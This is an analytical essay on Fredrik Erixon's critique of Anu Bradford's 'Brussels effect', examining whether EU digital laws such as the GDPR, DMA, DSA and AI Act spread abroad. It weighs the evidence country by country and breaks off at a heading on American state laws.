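# Fredrik Erixon's critique of the "Brussels effect" and the EU as a regulatory superpower

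## Fredrik Erixon, Anu Bradford and the idea of the Brussels effect

The Brussels effect is the spread of European Union rules beyond the EU through markets and imitation, without treaties or coercion. Anu Bradford, a professor at Columbia Law School, coined the term in 2012 and argues that the EU governs a large part of world commerce this way. Fredrik Erixon, a Swedish economist who runs a think tank in Brussels, argues that in digital technology this power is narrower and weaker than EU policymakers believe.

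Erixon and Bradford have not debated the Brussels effect in print. Erixon's only direct comment on Bradford is a short passage and a footnote in a co-authored 2022 paper, which acknowledges that several countries copied the EU's privacy law but denies that most did. The rest of his case is spread across papers and columns on trade, technology and EU legislation.

Four EU laws matter most here. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), in force since 2018, sets the conditions under which organisations may use personal data and gives people rights over data about them, including a right to demand its erasure. The Digital Markets Act (DMA) of 2022 sets rules in advance for the conduct of "gatekeepers", the largest platform companies. ECIPE's *What About Us?* (2025), a paper from Erixon's think tank that he did not write, lists seven of them: Google, Amazon, Apple, ByteDance, Meta, Microsoft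 and Booking.com. For example, a gatekeeper may not rank its own services above rivals' services in search results, and must let app developers tell users about cheaper offers elsewhere. The Digital Services Act (DSA), also of 2022, gives online platforms duties on illegal content, transparency and systemic risk. The AI Act of 2024 imposes more duties on riskier uses of AI, so software for screening job applicants is subject to more of them than a spam filter. It also sets rules for general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots. A 2026 law, the AI Omnibus, delays and amends parts of the AI Act.

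### Erixon and his think tank

Erixon was an analyst at JP Morgan and then chief economist of Timbro, a free-market institute in Stockholm, according to the Martens Centre's biography, *Fredrik Erixon*. He and Razeen Sally founded the European Centre for International Political Economy (ECIPE) in 2006, according to Advocata's *Fredrik Erixon*. Both Erixon and ECIPE advocate free trade and economic freedom.

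Erixon's best-known book, *The Innovation Illusion* (2016), written with Björn Weigel, tries to explain why growth, productivity and corporate investment in the West have weakened even though inventions seem plentiful. In their excerpt *Why Innovation Isn't Enough*, Erixon and Weigel argue that an economy gains from new technology mostly by adopting it, and much less by inventing it, and that Western companies have become bad at adopting it. The book blames four things, which the economist Niklas Elert sets out in a Swedish review, *En inte så gyllene medelålder* (2017): anonymous institutional owners who follow the market, managers who prize predictability, a phase of globalisation that rewards organisers of supply chains over challengers, and complex regulation. Erixon and Weigel argue that such regulation creates a "permission-based culture of innovation", which favours existing products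 over radically new ones. Regulation is only one of the four causes, though Erixon later blames EU rules for Europe's weakness in technology. If adoption matters most, a law that slows the spread of foreign technology harms Europe even where no European firm would have invented it.

Erixon is a fairly orthodox liberal on trade. In *How the Quest for Strategic Autonomy Could Undermine Europe's Power and Prosperity* (2021), he argued that a region with a shrinking share of the world economy cannot gain autonomy by cutting itself off, and that economic sovereignty invites retaliation. He does not favour big companies as such. In the same essay he attacked the French and German governments for wanting looser merger control so that Europe could grow industrial champions, and in an article with Oscar Guinea, summarised on ProMarket's *Fredrik Erixon* page, he warned that this would produce monopolies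 instead. In *Leadership in European Digital Policy*, Erixon, Lamprecht and colleagues (2022) conceded that EU-wide digital rules can reduce friction between member states and give young companies a larger home market, but complained that restrictive rules also make it harder to trade and work with the rest of the world.

Erixon, Guinea and colleagues (2022) disclosed in a footnote to *After the DMA, the DSA and the New AI regulation* that companies with a stake in digital regulation help pay for ECIPE's research in this field. They named nine: Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Bertelsmann, Ericsson, Rakuten, SAP and Siemens. The first four are now gatekeepers under the DMA, so they have helped pay for research on a law that binds them. ECIPE states that its industry partners neither influence its findings nor hold a veto over them.

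Critics of this arrangement need not believe that think tanks write whatever their funders want. SOMO's *Innovation or irrelevance*, from a Dutch group that investigates multinational companies, accepts that each think tank may believe its own analysis. In SOMO's view, companies fund the think tanks because that analysis will mostly support them. This seems a fair point about how many papers of a certain kind reach officials in Brussels, and perhaps about which questions think tanks study at all, but it does not show whether any paper's argument is sound. Erixon had expressed his suspicion of complex regulation in print six years before the DMA became law, and readers can check whether other countries copied the GDPR.

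By contrast, modelled estimates depend on assumptions that an outsider can't easily test. SOMO singles out a forecast that the new platform rules would reduce EU employment by two million jobs and GDP by €85 billion. A former chief competition economist of the European Commission disputed the forecast, which came from ECIPE's *Economic Costs of Ex ante Regulations*, a 2020 paper that Google supported. Hosuk Lee-Makiyama and Badri Narayanan Gopalakrishnan, not Erixon, wrote the paper. However, when campaigners sent questions to seven organisations and individuals for Corporate Europe Observatory's *The lobby network* (2021), ECIPE was one of two that replied before publication.

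### What Bradford claims

Bradford introduced the idea in a 2012 law review article. In *Exporting Standards* (2014), a shorter version of the article, she argued that market forces alone can turn EU standards into global ones. She expanded the idea in a 2020 book, *The Brussels Effect*, which ECIPE invited her to discuss at a seminar, *Defining the Brussels Effect and its Implications for the EU and others*.

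This happens in two ways. In the de facto effect, companies apply EU rules to their business worldwide because one standard is cheaper than several. In the de jure effect, other governments write EU-style rules into their own law. In Bradford's original account, the first effect leads to the second because exporters that have already paid to meet the EU standard lobby at home for the same rule, so that domestic competitors have to pay too. In a later interview, *The European Union in a globalised world* (2021), she added ways that EU rules can spread to other countries' laws without lobbying. EU statutes are detailed and exist in many languages, so they are convenient for a country with few regulators to copy. Either effect can therefore occur without the other. A parliament may copy the GDPR even if companies run separate systems for Europe, and companies may follow the GDPR everywhere even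 if the US Congress passes no similar law.

In Bradford's account, many companies would prefer laxer rules but adjust to the EU's because losing European customers would cost them more. She calls her purpose descriptive and leaves aside whether strict rules are efficient. Her thesis could therefore be true even if the rules hurt Europe's own economy, a question she took up in later work.

The Brussels effect requires five conditions to hold at once. The first is market size, meaning how much a company sells in the EU compared with what it sells, or could sell, elsewhere. A social network with a hundred million European users can't replace them by signing up more Americans. By contrast, EU rules on recyclable car parts had hardly any influence on American carmakers, who sold virtually no cars in the EU.

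A large market gives a jurisdiction little influence abroad without regulatory capacity, meaning institutions that can write rules and punish those who break them. Under the Digital Markets Act (DMA), for example, the European Commission can fine a gatekeeper up to 10 per cent of its worldwide turnover.

The EU must also want stringent standards, since a company that meets the strictest rule will usually satisfy the laxer ones too. Bradford's example is online hate speech. European law restricts speech that American law protects, so a platform that wants one policy for all its users has reason to follow the European standard. But she notes in the same interview that platforms do not adopt China's still stricter speech rules, because users elsewhere would not accept them. This seems at odds with her unqualified statement that "the more stringent regulator prevails", and suggests that a rule's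 spread also depends partly on whether users see it as legitimate.

Fourth, the targets of the rules must be inelastic, meaning unable to move away. Consumers mostly stay where they are, so an app company that moves its headquarters from Dublin to Singapore must still comply with the GDPR for its Irish users. Capital and some technical work move more easily. Erixon cited observers who expected the AI Act, then still a proposal, to drive AI development to other countries.

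Bradford considers the last condition, non-divisibility, the most important to her analysis. It holds when legal, technical or economic obstacles make it impractical for a company to keep different standards in different markets. Bradford wrote in 2014 that Google found it technically hard to isolate its collection of European data and therefore adjusted its global operations to European privacy rules. DVDs, by contrast, were divisible because region codes let film distributors treat each market separately. She conceded that technical obstacles may disappear, and that strict rules can give companies a reason to build products that are easier to divide by market. This is a large concession for software, since developers can often switch a feature on or off by country.

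The Brussels effect is different from a law's extraterritorial reach, though the two are easily confused. The GDPR applies to a Brazilian shop that sells to people in France, and it would do so even if no company changed how it treated its other customers. The Brussels effect begins when the shop gives Brazilians the same treatment although EU law doesn't require it. Not all of Bradford's examples fit this distinction. In 2001 the EU blocked General Electric's $42 billion purchase of Honeywell, which ended the deal worldwide because the companies couldn't merge only outside Europe. The EU exercised real power, but neither company chose to extend a European standard to its business elsewhere. Similarly, a list of foreign companies that obey EU law inside the EU is evidence of the law's reach, but only weak evidence of the Brussels effect.

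### One version, two versions or none

Suppose, as an invented example, that a firm's photo app earns €100 million a year outside the EU, and the EU then bans the kind of advertising the app relies on. The firm can build a strict version that complies, which would earn €20 million a year in the EU after the cost of building it. The firm's choice then depends on how much it would cost each year to run both versions and how much it would lose outside the EU by using the strict version there too.

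If the firm sells the strict version everywhere, it earns €120 million a year minus the loss abroad. If it sells two versions, it earns €120 million minus the cost of running both. If it stays out of Europe, it earns €100 million. The table shows what happens when these figures vary, with all amounts in millions of euros a year.

| EU profit | Cost of two versions | Loss abroad | Strict everywhere | Two versions | Stay out of EU | Best choice |
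|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 12 | 5 | 115 | 108 | 100 | Strict everywhere |
| 20 | 12 | 30 | 90 | 108 | 100 | Two versions |
| 20 | 25 | 30 | 90 | 95 | 100 | Stay out |
| 4 | 12 | 5 | 99 | 92 | 100 | Stay out |

The firm adopts the EU rule worldwide when the resulting loss abroad is smaller than both the cost of a second version and its European profit. It sells separate versions when the cost of the second is the smallest of the three amounts, and it withholds the product from Europe when the European profit is the smallest. Only the top row is a de facto Brussels effect. In the second row, the law protects only Europeans. In the third and fourth, Europeans go without the app, which is the sort of loss that Erixon and colleagues call dynamic. Such a loss arises because a firm changes what it offers, and an estimate of direct compliance costs leaves it out.

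The top and bottom rows differ only in the value of the European market. Erixon's worry about Europe's shrinking weight therefore bears on Bradford's theory, although a falling share of world GDP need not mean a falling share of any one company's profits. Reputation can have the opposite effect, because if users outside Europe like the stricter privacy settings, the loss abroad shrinks and may even become a gain.

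Bradford thought that companies rarely give up the European market, which is plausible when the choice is whether to leave entirely. But a software firm can also stay in Europe, keep selling most of its products there and withhold a single feature, for a few months or permanently. It then makes the calculation in the table separately for each feature, and the results may differ.

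## Erixon's case that EU digital rules will not become world standards

When the European Commission proposed the DMA, the DSA and the AI Act, it predicted that other large digital markets would pass similar laws. In the introduction to their 2022 paper, Erixon and colleagues granted that this prediction had some basis, since several countries had largely copied the GDPR and governments elsewhere were already planning to regulate large platforms. But they wrote that most countries had not copied the GDPR, and that those that had were "typically countries with a strong economic orientation towards the EU". They also thought the EU had no first-mover advantage with the newer laws, because other governments were already designing their own platform rules, which seemed to differ from the EU's.

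They gave no count or source for either claim about the GDPR. A few months earlier, Erixon had given broader reasons for doubt in his essay on strategic autonomy, arguing that Europe's share of the world economy was shrinking and that the EU had little ambition left for new trade deals, which could spread its rules abroad. Some of these claims have held up much better than others.

### Who copied the GDPR

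Most countries now have a privacy law. Greenleaf's *172 countries with data privacy laws* gives the total for March 2025. In *Notes on the updated Global Privacy Law and DPA Directory*, a survey for an association of privacy professionals, Simpson found that 179 of 240 jurisdictions, with about 80 per cent of the world's people, had such laws.

These totals are a poor measure of copying, because many of the laws are older than the GDPR. Greenleaf's count had passed 100 by 2015, according to MLex's *Once a global rarity, data protection laws 'becoming ubiquitous,' new research shows*, and the EU adopted the GDPR in 2016. The pace has since quickened, with an average of 5.4 new countries a year since 2020, compared with 3.3 a year over the whole period since 1973, though the growth of the internet could explain some of that. The totals also miss much copying, because a country that rewrites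 an old law along European lines does not add to the count. Greenleaf (2025), in *Global data privacy laws 2025*, concluded for the first time that such revisions now matter more than countries' first privacy laws. Albania, for example, replaced its 2008 privacy law in December 2024 with one that explicitly follows the GDPR, according to CEPA, an American think tank that maps the spread of EU digital rules.

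Greenleaf told MLex that the GDPR is generally the most important single influence on a new or revised data protection law, but that countries differ a great deal in which parts they adopt. So Erixon and colleagues are probably right if copying means adopting the whole GDPR, but probably wrong about recent laws if it means using the GDPR as the main model. There is some reason to prefer the stricter test, because a country could have a GDPR-style statute without much of the GDPR's protection. Ylönen argues in *Reconceptualizing the Brussels Effect amidst the looming tech oligarchy* that multinational companies lobby other governments for laws that look European but are weaker in content, and he thinks this happened with the GDPR.

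The claim about economic ties is harder to test, since nearly every country trades with the EU. Albania, which hopes to join the EU, fits the claim well. But IAPP's *Identifying global privacy laws, relevant DPAs* lists Brazil, Thailand, China, Saudi Arabia and India among the countries that passed their first comprehensive privacy laws in the 2020s and finds a strong GDPR influence in each. These countries are much less dependent on Europe than Albania is.

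Still, the EU can reward countries that copy its rules. Personal data can flow freely from the EU to another country once the Commission issues an "adequacy decision", which certifies that the country protects data about as well as the EU does. *How the Brussels Effect Hinders Innovation in the Global South*, a paper from ITIF, a Washington think tank that opposes GDPR-style laws, calls this coercion and cites research in which countries with such decisions saw their digital trade grow by up to 14 per cent. But ITIF also says that India, Kenya, Brazil and South Africa had all adopted GDPR-style rules without receiving a decision. They may have hoped for one later, or they may simply have wanted a privacy law and used the EU's as a ready-made model. CEPA thinks both motives are at work.

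Even if Erixon is right about economic ties, his point is a weak objection to Bradford's theory. She argues that influence comes from access to a large market, so the countries that most need the European market should copy EU rules the most. *The Global Race to Rein in Big Tech* (Jiravuttipong 2026) reports that Bradford, Adam Chilton and Katerina Linos found something like this in competition law. Countries near the EU tend to converge on the European model, while distant countries with capable regulators, such as Australia, adopt the parts that suit them.

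### Copies of the Digital Markets Act

Jiravuttipong, a doctoral candidate in law at Berkeley, traced proposals for DMA-style laws through five stages, from a politician's first announcement to enforcement, and found that they spread fast. Several governments started on their own versions while the DMA was still a draft, contrary to theories that governments wait until a law has worked somewhere. Jiravuttipong attributes this partly to the lack of an equally detailed rival model. The DMA also appeals to agencies with few staff because it was meant to spare regulators the slow economic analysis that an ordinary competition case requires.

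However, most of what spread was proposals. The table combines Jiravuttipong's findings with CEPA's *Mapping the Brussels Effect* and, for Japan, Truth on the Market's *Japan’s Experiment in Regulating Mobile Competition the European Way*.

| Country | Law or proposal | Position in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Japan | Rules for smartphone operating systems, app stores, browsers and search engines, aimed at Apple and Google | In force |
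| United Kingdom | The regulator chooses firms with "strategic market status" and writes rules of conduct for each | In force |
| South Korea | Several bills, including a DMA-style one proposed in December 2023 | Withdrawn |
| India | A 2024 draft with lower size thresholds than the DMA | Withdrawn |
| Brazil | A 2022 bill, now stalled, and a 2025 bill that would amend existing competition law | Before Congress |
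| Australia | A government proposal for rules sector by sector | No law yet |
| South Africa | Binding orders that followed a market inquiry | No DMA-style statute |

Only Japan and the UK had a comparable law in force, and neither copied the DMA's design. Japan's law is much narrower, and its regulator prefers consultation to confrontation. The British regulator has more discretion and can decide case by case which firms to cover and what to require of them. Erixon and colleagues had correctly written in 2022 that the UK was considering a different model. In March 2025, CEPA also listed Kazakhstan, Nigeria and Uzbekistan as adopters of similar rules, but it noted that the Kazakh law leaves out the DMA's more far-reaching parts and that Uzbekistan's rules do not strictly apply in advance.

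Erixon and colleagues were also partly right about the first-mover advantage. South Korea forced app stores to accept other payment systems in 2021, a year before the EU adopted the DMA, and Japan was working on app-store rules at about the same time. But others still worked from the EU's text. The explanatory note to Brazil's 2022 bill cited the DMA and described the bill as a less detailed version that would let regulators respond faster. South Africa's competition authority went further, in a way that a count of statutes would miss. It told Google that it would accept the changes Google makes under one article of the DMA, adapted to local conditions, as compliance with the authority's own order.

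The withdrawn bills failed for reasons that had little to do with Europe's economic weight. The Korean bill would have covered the domestic companies Naver and Kakao, which lobbied against it alongside the US Chamber of Commerce. The president's party then lost the 2024 parliamentary election. In Brazil, the legislator in charge of the first bill said in April 2024 that he wanted to see how the DMA worked in Europe before proceeding with it.

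Companies have mostly kept their DMA changes in Europe. Meta has not extended the ad-free subscription it sells Europeans to other regions, and Apple's app-store terms now differ between countries. In Bradford's original account, companies adopt an EU rule everywhere and then lobby at home for a matching law. With the DMA, companies complied only where they had to and lobbied against matching laws, but governments copied the text anyway. The DMA therefore has some de jure effect but very little de facto effect.

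### The Digital Services Act and American opposition

Erixon and colleagues expected other countries to regulate online content by different methods from the DSA's, and often less strictly. They thought the EU went unusually far in making large platforms manage "systemic risks", such as threats to elections, and in making marketplaces check who was selling through them.

The UK did choose its own method. The British government published its plans for online safety in April 2019, twenty months before the Commission proposed the DSA, so the Online Safety Act of 2023 is hardly a copy. But the Act is not clearly laxer than the DSA. Platforms must assess the risk that users will encounter illegal content and, where children are likely to use the service, content harmful to children. The regulator, Ofcom, can fine them up to 10 per cent of their worldwide revenue. The Act puts less emphasis than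 the DSA on elections and more on age checks. Australia also chose its own approach, and in December 2025 it became the first country to enforce a ban on social media for children under sixteen. Indonesia is closer to what the Commission had in mind, since officials there have cited both the DSA and the DMA in discussions of new platform rules, according to CEPA.

The United States opposes the DSA. In December 2025 it imposed a visa ban on Thierry Breton, a former EU commissioner who had worked on the EU's platform laws, over the DSA's supposed effect on free speech in America. A law that changed only what Europeans could post and read would be unlikely to threaten American speech, so American officials seem to be assuming something like a de facto Brussels effect. The ban is evidence of what they believe, but finding out whether they are right would require comparing how platforms moderated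 American posts before and after the DSA.

The United States is also pressing countries that are thinking of copying the EU. In a February 2025 memorandum, the president threatened tariffs in response to foreign rules and fines that hit American technology companies. In December 2025 the US trade representative cancelled an annual meeting with South Korea because of its digital proposals, even though the Korean bill would have covered Korean firms as well. Jiravuttipong concludes that adopting the EU's model now costs more. Governments must now consider their exports to America as well as whether the DMA suits their markets.

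### Does a shrinking economy matter?

This pressure fits the argument of Erixon's 2021 essay fairly well. Erixon expected the EU to produce less than 10 per cent of world output by 2050, and cited a Commission forecast that 85 per cent of growth in the following years would come from outside the EU. He argued that Europe, once called an economic giant and a political pygmy, would soon not be an economic giant either, or at least not one that could use its economy to get its way. He gave the planned carbon charge on imports as an example of the EU acting alone despite likely retaliation from other countries. "Such unilateralism may be politically cost-free if you are an economic giant", he wrote, but not when your share of the world economy is much smaller.

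He was equally gloomy about trade policy. The only major new agreement ready for ratification was with Mercosur, the South American trade bloc, and EU member states were blocking it. The Commission still wanted other countries to follow its digital rules, but it offered them little new access to the European market in return. He concluded that the agenda of exporting EU regulation "has run out of steam".

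Trade deals have carried EU rules abroad. Jiravuttipong notes that the EU often made a competition law a condition of a free trade agreement. But the Brussels effect, as Bradford defines it, doesn't need treaties, so a weak trade policy would close a different route for spreading EU rules. Erixon's description is also out of date. He saw little energy in the EU's negotiations with New Zealand, among others, but that agreement took effect in 2024, and the EU concluded its talks with Mercosur that December.

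Zach Meyers has replied more directly to the argument about size, though he wasn't addressing Erixon. In *Ignore the nay-sayers* (2023), he argued that the biggest importers set the rules of cross-border trade, whatever the size of their economies. He made the case at more length in Competition Policy International's *If the “Brussels effect” fades in tech markets* (2025). The EU takes about 30 per cent of the world's services imports, he wrote, and its lead over other importers has grown since 2012. Meta earned 22 per cent of its revenue in Europe and Apple 24 per cent, more than either earned anywhere else outside the United States. A carmaker that finds European rules too strict can ship its cars to another country, but a social network can't replace lost European revenue this way because it already serves everyone who wants to join.

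This seems right, since Bradford's condition of market size also concerns what companies sell, and Erixon's forecast for 2050 has little bearing on Meta's accounts today. But the company figures somewhat overstate the EU's share, because Apple's "Europe" includes India, the Middle East and Africa, and Meta's includes Turkey.

The bigger problem is that import figures show why companies stay in Europe but not that they will apply European rules elsewhere. Meyers replies that software is often harder to split by region than it looks. When one person comments on another's post, a social network has to link data about both of them, so it can't easily treat Europeans' data separately. But he also gives several examples of companies that did split their products. Microsoft sold versions of Windows without its own media player or browser only in Europe, and Google changed its shopping results only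 there.

Meyers blames poor regulation for these cases. He argues that a company will look bad if it gives Europeans a better product and refuses it to everyone else, but has every reason to keep a change in Europe if the change annoys its users. He adds that the EU weakens its influence when it sets conditions that other countries cannot realistically meet, and when it passes laws too fast to check how they fit together. By 2025 he thought the number of services withheld from Europe was growing, and that the EU might already have done enough to start weakening the Brussels effect in technology. His defence therefore depends on better laws, and he and Erixon hold similar views on that point. They disagree about whether good laws from a slow-growing economy would still spread.

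### ECIPE's warning that the DMA is spreading

Erixon's own think tank has since published a paper by Bauer, Pandya and Sharma, *EU Export of Regulatory Overreach* (2025), that treats the spread of the DMA as real and dangerous. They describe the DMA as an example of the Brussels effect and write that it has prompted India, South Africa, Brazil and Indonesia to introduce or consider similar laws.

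They worry mainly about institutions. The DMA relies on broad ideas such as fairness, which give regulators wide discretion. In a country with weak courts and more corruption, they argue, officials could use that discretion to favour companies with political connections, and foreign technology firms might therefore invest less. The risk of favouritism is plausible, and Jiravuttipong, who is much less hostile to such laws, also finds that countries adapting the DMA tend to lower its thresholds and widen regulators' powers.

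The evidence of harm is weaker. Bauer and colleagues cite an estimate that the DMA and DSA could cost European businesses €71 billion, but it assumes that the laws raise business customers' spending on technology by 5 per cent. They also suggest that South Africa's inquiry into online platforms might discourage Amazon from entering the country, but Amazon opened its store there in May 2024, ten months after the inquiry's final report.

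ECIPE's claims that EU rules are spreading harmfully and that they will not become world standards are largely compatible. A law may spread to a handful of countries, and do damage there, without becoming a global norm. The two papers also looked at different places. Erixon and colleagues had the UK and the United States in mind, while Bauer and colleagues wrote about emerging economies. Jiravuttipong finds a similar division, in which Japan and Australia chose narrow rules for particular services, whereas India and Brazil proposed broad ones like the DMA. The papers are also three years apart, and countries made new proposals in that time.

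If India, Brazil and Indonesia are following the EU, the 2022 claim about economic ties doesn't fit the DMA, because the countries imitating it do not typically depend on the European market. But "introduce or consider" is a broad phrase, and India has since withdrawn its draft while Brazil's first bill has stalled. Bauer and colleagues were right that governments far from Europe wanted to imitate the DMA, but few of them have so far passed such a law.

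## The AI Act as a test of the argument

Erixon has written about the AI Act since it was a draft. He has claimed that it drives AI development out of Europe and that few other countries would regulate AI the way the EU does. Evidence could in principle settle both claims, but the evidence for the second is much better than for the first.

### From a warning to a call for replacement

In his 2021 essay, Erixon called the draft Act's risk classes extraordinarily complex. He reported that many observers expected AI development in several industries to move to countries with freer rules, "before the application and the potential use is even known". The worry makes some sense for a general technology. A company whose software ranks documents may not yet know whether it will sell to libraries or to employers sifting job applications, and only the use by employers is high-risk. But Erixon cited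 only one opinion article as an example of these observers, and the final Act largely exempts research and development before a product goes on the market.

In their 2022 paper, Erixon and colleagues added that other countries were preparing AI rules too, but that few were doing so "in the same way as the EU". They didn't think any country with a significant AI industry wanted to leave it unregulated, and they accepted that people might use AI more if they trusted it more. They objected that the Commission had counted only the direct costs of compliance. They expected the Act to have a greater effect on countries with advanced AI-intensive industries, such as health care and transport.

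By autumn 2025 many politicians and companies wanted to pause the AI Act. Mario Draghi, the former Italian prime minister, asked the EU to delay the rules for high-risk systems until it better understood their drawbacks, according to Sifted's *Draghi joins calls to pause EU AI Act*. Dozens of start-ups and investors had also signed an open letter calling for a pause. Erixon argued instead, in *Should the EU Pause its AI Act?*, that the EU should cancel the Act and write a better one.

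Erixon started from a newspaper interview with Gabriele Mazzini, the Act's lead author, who had since left the Commission. Mazzini criticized the sections on general-purpose models, which he said lawmakers had rushed into a nearly finished law after ChatGPT appeared. Erixon's post dates ChatGPT's launch to early 2024, shortly before the EU adopted the Act. But OpenAI released it in November 2022, so lawmakers had more than a year to write the new sections, though they may still have written them badly.

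Erixon thought Mazzini's diagnosis was too narrow. He argued that the Act's basic legal concepts are also flawed, because it tries to turn broad rights into requirements for a single technology that keeps changing. He thought a pause would not fix these problems. He granted that it could give confused companies time to get clearer guidance and help Europe, which lags in AI investment, present itself as a good place to build AI, but he thought one or two years was too short for either.

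Finally, Erixon argued that EU laws affecting AI compound one another, so the EU should review them together. The GDPR restricts the data that developers can use for training, and some had cited the DMA and the Data Act, a law on access to data from connected devices, as reasons for keeping new AI services out of Europe. His "hunch" was that delaying or changing the AI Act alone would have little effect on technology or the economy.

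This is a more modest view of the Act than the post's title suggests. If the hunch is right, replacing the Act would do little for European AI unless the EU rewrote several other laws too. Erixon also said little about which legal concepts he would drop. Schrepel was more specific in The Regulatory Review's *Pauses Will Not Fix the European Union’s AI Act* (2025). The Act originally tied duties to the sector in which a company used AI, but chatbots are used across sectors, so lawmakers had to add a second layer of rules based on what a model can do. Schrepel also complained that the EU doesn't continuously monitor the Act's effects and is slow to adjust its technical details.

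### The companies that left

Half a year later Erixon made much stronger claims about the Act's effects. In *Europe's AI overregulation*, Erixon (2026) wrote that since spring 2024 he had been counting the European AI companies that had left because of overregulation, and that the total had reached 74 by March 2026. After hearing him mention this at an event, someone from the German tech community surveyed a network of start-ups and reported 136 departures in eighteen months, all blamed on the Act's complexity. According to Erixon, these founders had moved their whole operation abroad, not just their registration.

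He published neither a list of companies nor a method for either count. Readers can't tell whether the two counts overlap, what the survey asked, or how it treated a founder who left for several reasons. His larger count, of 136 companies driven out by the Act alone, also fits poorly with his earlier hunch that changing the Act alone would make little difference. The Act could, however, have been the final reason to leave for firms that already struggled with other rules.

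Erixon marvelled that a law could do this before it had fully taken effect. But the timing is also a reason for doubt, since the high-risk rules did not yet apply to anyone. Still, a start-up that needs two years to build a product will consider the rules that will apply when it launches. But moving abroad gives little relief to a company that still wants European customers, because the Act also covers foreign providers that sell in the EU. Leaving makes most sense for a start-up that is ready to give up the European market or wants something else abroad, such as American investors.

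Companies were also leaving long before the Act. Draghi's 2024 report on European competitiveness found that nearly 30 per cent of the unicorns (start-ups that reached a value of $1 billion) founded in Europe between 2008 and 2021 had moved their headquarters abroad, mostly to the United States. Moving a headquarters is less drastic than the moves Erixon describes, so the figures aren't directly comparable, but a count of departures means little without an earlier rate to compare it with. Uuk and Tamkivi (2025) argued that Europe's bureaucracy holds start-ups back and that this problem is separate from its AI rules. Uuk works for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for AI regulation, but Tamkivi is a partner in a fund that invests in European start-ups.

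To show that the Act caused the moves, a researcher would need the companies' names, their departure dates and some record of where their engineers went. The most useful comparison would be between start-ups whose products count as high-risk and those the Act hardly affects. If the Act is responsible, departures should have risen mainly in the first group after 2024. The researcher would also have to count AI companies that moved to Europe or started there. No independent data of this kind seem to exist, so the tally is best treated as anecdotal evidence from a well-placed source.

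Erixon also cited Roland Busch, the head of Siemens, who told Bloomberg that much of the company's €1 billion investment in industrial AI would go to the United States because of Europe's regulatory burden. This is better evidence in one respect, because a named executive was describing his own company's plans. But the EU was renegotiating the Act at the time, and Siemens had an interest in the result.

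### Can companies split AI by region?

If companies stay in the European market, the next issue is whether they follow the AI Act elsewhere. The Act seems to meet Bradford's condition of stringency, and European consumers won't move abroad to get a different chatbot. Regulatory capacity is more doubtful, since the EU still lacks many of the technical standards companies need to comply. But most of the disagreement has been about non-divisibility, which depends on whether a company can sensibly keep one version for Europe and another for everyone else.

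In *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence*, Siegmann and Anderljung (2022) expected both de facto and de jure effects for parts of the Act. They reasoned that a separate European version can require "early forking", where developers change something fundamental near the start and then maintain two sets of technology in parallel. They thought a de facto effect particularly likely for medical devices, some software for managing workers and certain legal technology, but less likely for credit scoring, where markets are more regional. They estimated that high-risk products made up 5 to 15 per cent of the EU's AI market, so even a complete de facto effect for these products would have had a limited scope.

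Alex Engler was more sceptical in Brookings' *The EU AI Act will have global impact*, also from 2022. He compared LinkedIn with a firm that builds hiring software for individual employers. LinkedIn's algorithms learn from a single worldwide network of users, so changes made for Europe would probably reach everyone. The hiring firm already builds separate models for different jobs and languages, and can save money by following the Act only in Europe. Engler expected websites everywhere to disclose that their chatbots are AI, because adding a notice is easy, but he thought this would change little.

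Three years later, Crum (2025) concluded in *Brussels effect or experimentalism?* that AI applications are far from non-divisible. A social network is valuable because everyone is on it, whereas customers can often switch between AI models easily. Crum expected providers to adapt their products to each country, fragmenting the market, and governments to borrow selectively from one another. He noted that Bradford, in a 2023 book that never mentions ChatGPT, had written that AI "may well be the next frontier of the Brussels Effect".

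Crum seems right about applications but less so about the models underneath. Training a leading model is so expensive that a company has good reason to sell the same one everywhere. If the Act makes the company test that model for dangerous abilities, Americans use a tested model too, even though no American law required the test. The features built on top of the model are much easier to divide by region. By June 2026 Apple had not released its new Siri AI in the EU, according to Axios' *5 takeaways from Europe's tech chief on AI* (2026). The EU's technology commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, called this Apple's own decision and said that nothing in the DMA prevented the release. Whatever the cause, Apple was able to withhold an AI product from one region.

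The most recent argument that the Brussels effect is reviving draws on company disclosures. Hajdari (2026), in *How the EU AI Act is reshaping company rules*, reported a Thomson Reuters Foundation analysis of 2,973 companies. Of those that cited the Act, 47 per cent had their headquarters outside the EU, and American companies were the largest national group among them. The Brussels Times opinion article *Is the EU AI Act reviving the Brussels Effect?* used these findings to argue that global companies may find it simplest and safest to adopt the Act as their benchmark everywhere.

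The 47 per cent represents few companies. Only 13 per cent of the sample had any formal framework for governing AI, and 53 per cent of those frameworks referred to the Act, so the non-EU group comes to roughly 96 companies, or 3 per cent of the sample. Hajdari wrote that these companies have no legal obligation to follow the Act, but those that sell AI in Europe do. Greenleaf's *EU AI Act* treats such legal reach separately from other ways EU standards spread. The disclosures would be better evidence if they showed, for example, that an American employer applied the Act's checks to job applicants in Ohio.

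The evidence is stronger for general-purpose models. Microsoft, Google, OpenAI and xAI have accepted at least parts of the EU's code of practice, a voluntary guide to complying with the Act's rules for such models. They did so to keep access to the European market, according to the same analysis, but some of the testing probably benefits users elsewhere.

### Which countries have copied the Act

Few governments have copied the AI Act. Anda Bologa's *Burying the Brussels Effect*, published by CEPA, found only Canada and Brazil drafting similar frameworks, while Peru had already passed two laws that resemble the EU's. The UK, Australia, New Zealand, Switzerland, Singapore and Japan had all chosen lighter approaches. Norway is adopting the Act, but the European Economic Area treaty commits it to taking over much of the EU's single-market law, so this isn't a Brussels effect in Bradford's sense.

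The list of imitators has since shrunk. Canada's bill died in January 2025, when the prime minister suspended Parliament. Brazil's Senate approved its bill in December 2024, after industry had weakened some of the provisions on high-risk AI. The bill was still before the lower house at the end of 2025. Japan passed an AI law in May 2025, but it mainly promotes research and use and contains no fines.

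South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, resembles the EU's AI Act in its language of risk and transparency and its category of "high-impact" systems. However, developers of such systems file a risk review with a ministry and need no outside audit. The largest fine is 30 million won, or about €21,000, whereas the EU can fine a company up to €35 million or 7 per cent of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Korea also pairs the rules with tax breaks and research money for its own AI companies.

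The 2022 remark by Erixon and colleagues therefore still holds. Bologa's explanations have little to do with Europe's shrinking share of the world economy, which Erixon had stressed. The Act combines product safety, fundamental rights and voluntary codes in a way even EU lawyers find hard to follow, and it makes companies pay for assessments before launch. Many governments also see more benefit than risk in AI, whereas they did not see privacy violations that way. Bologa thought a scandal or a fatal accident could still make the Act attractive.

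### American state laws

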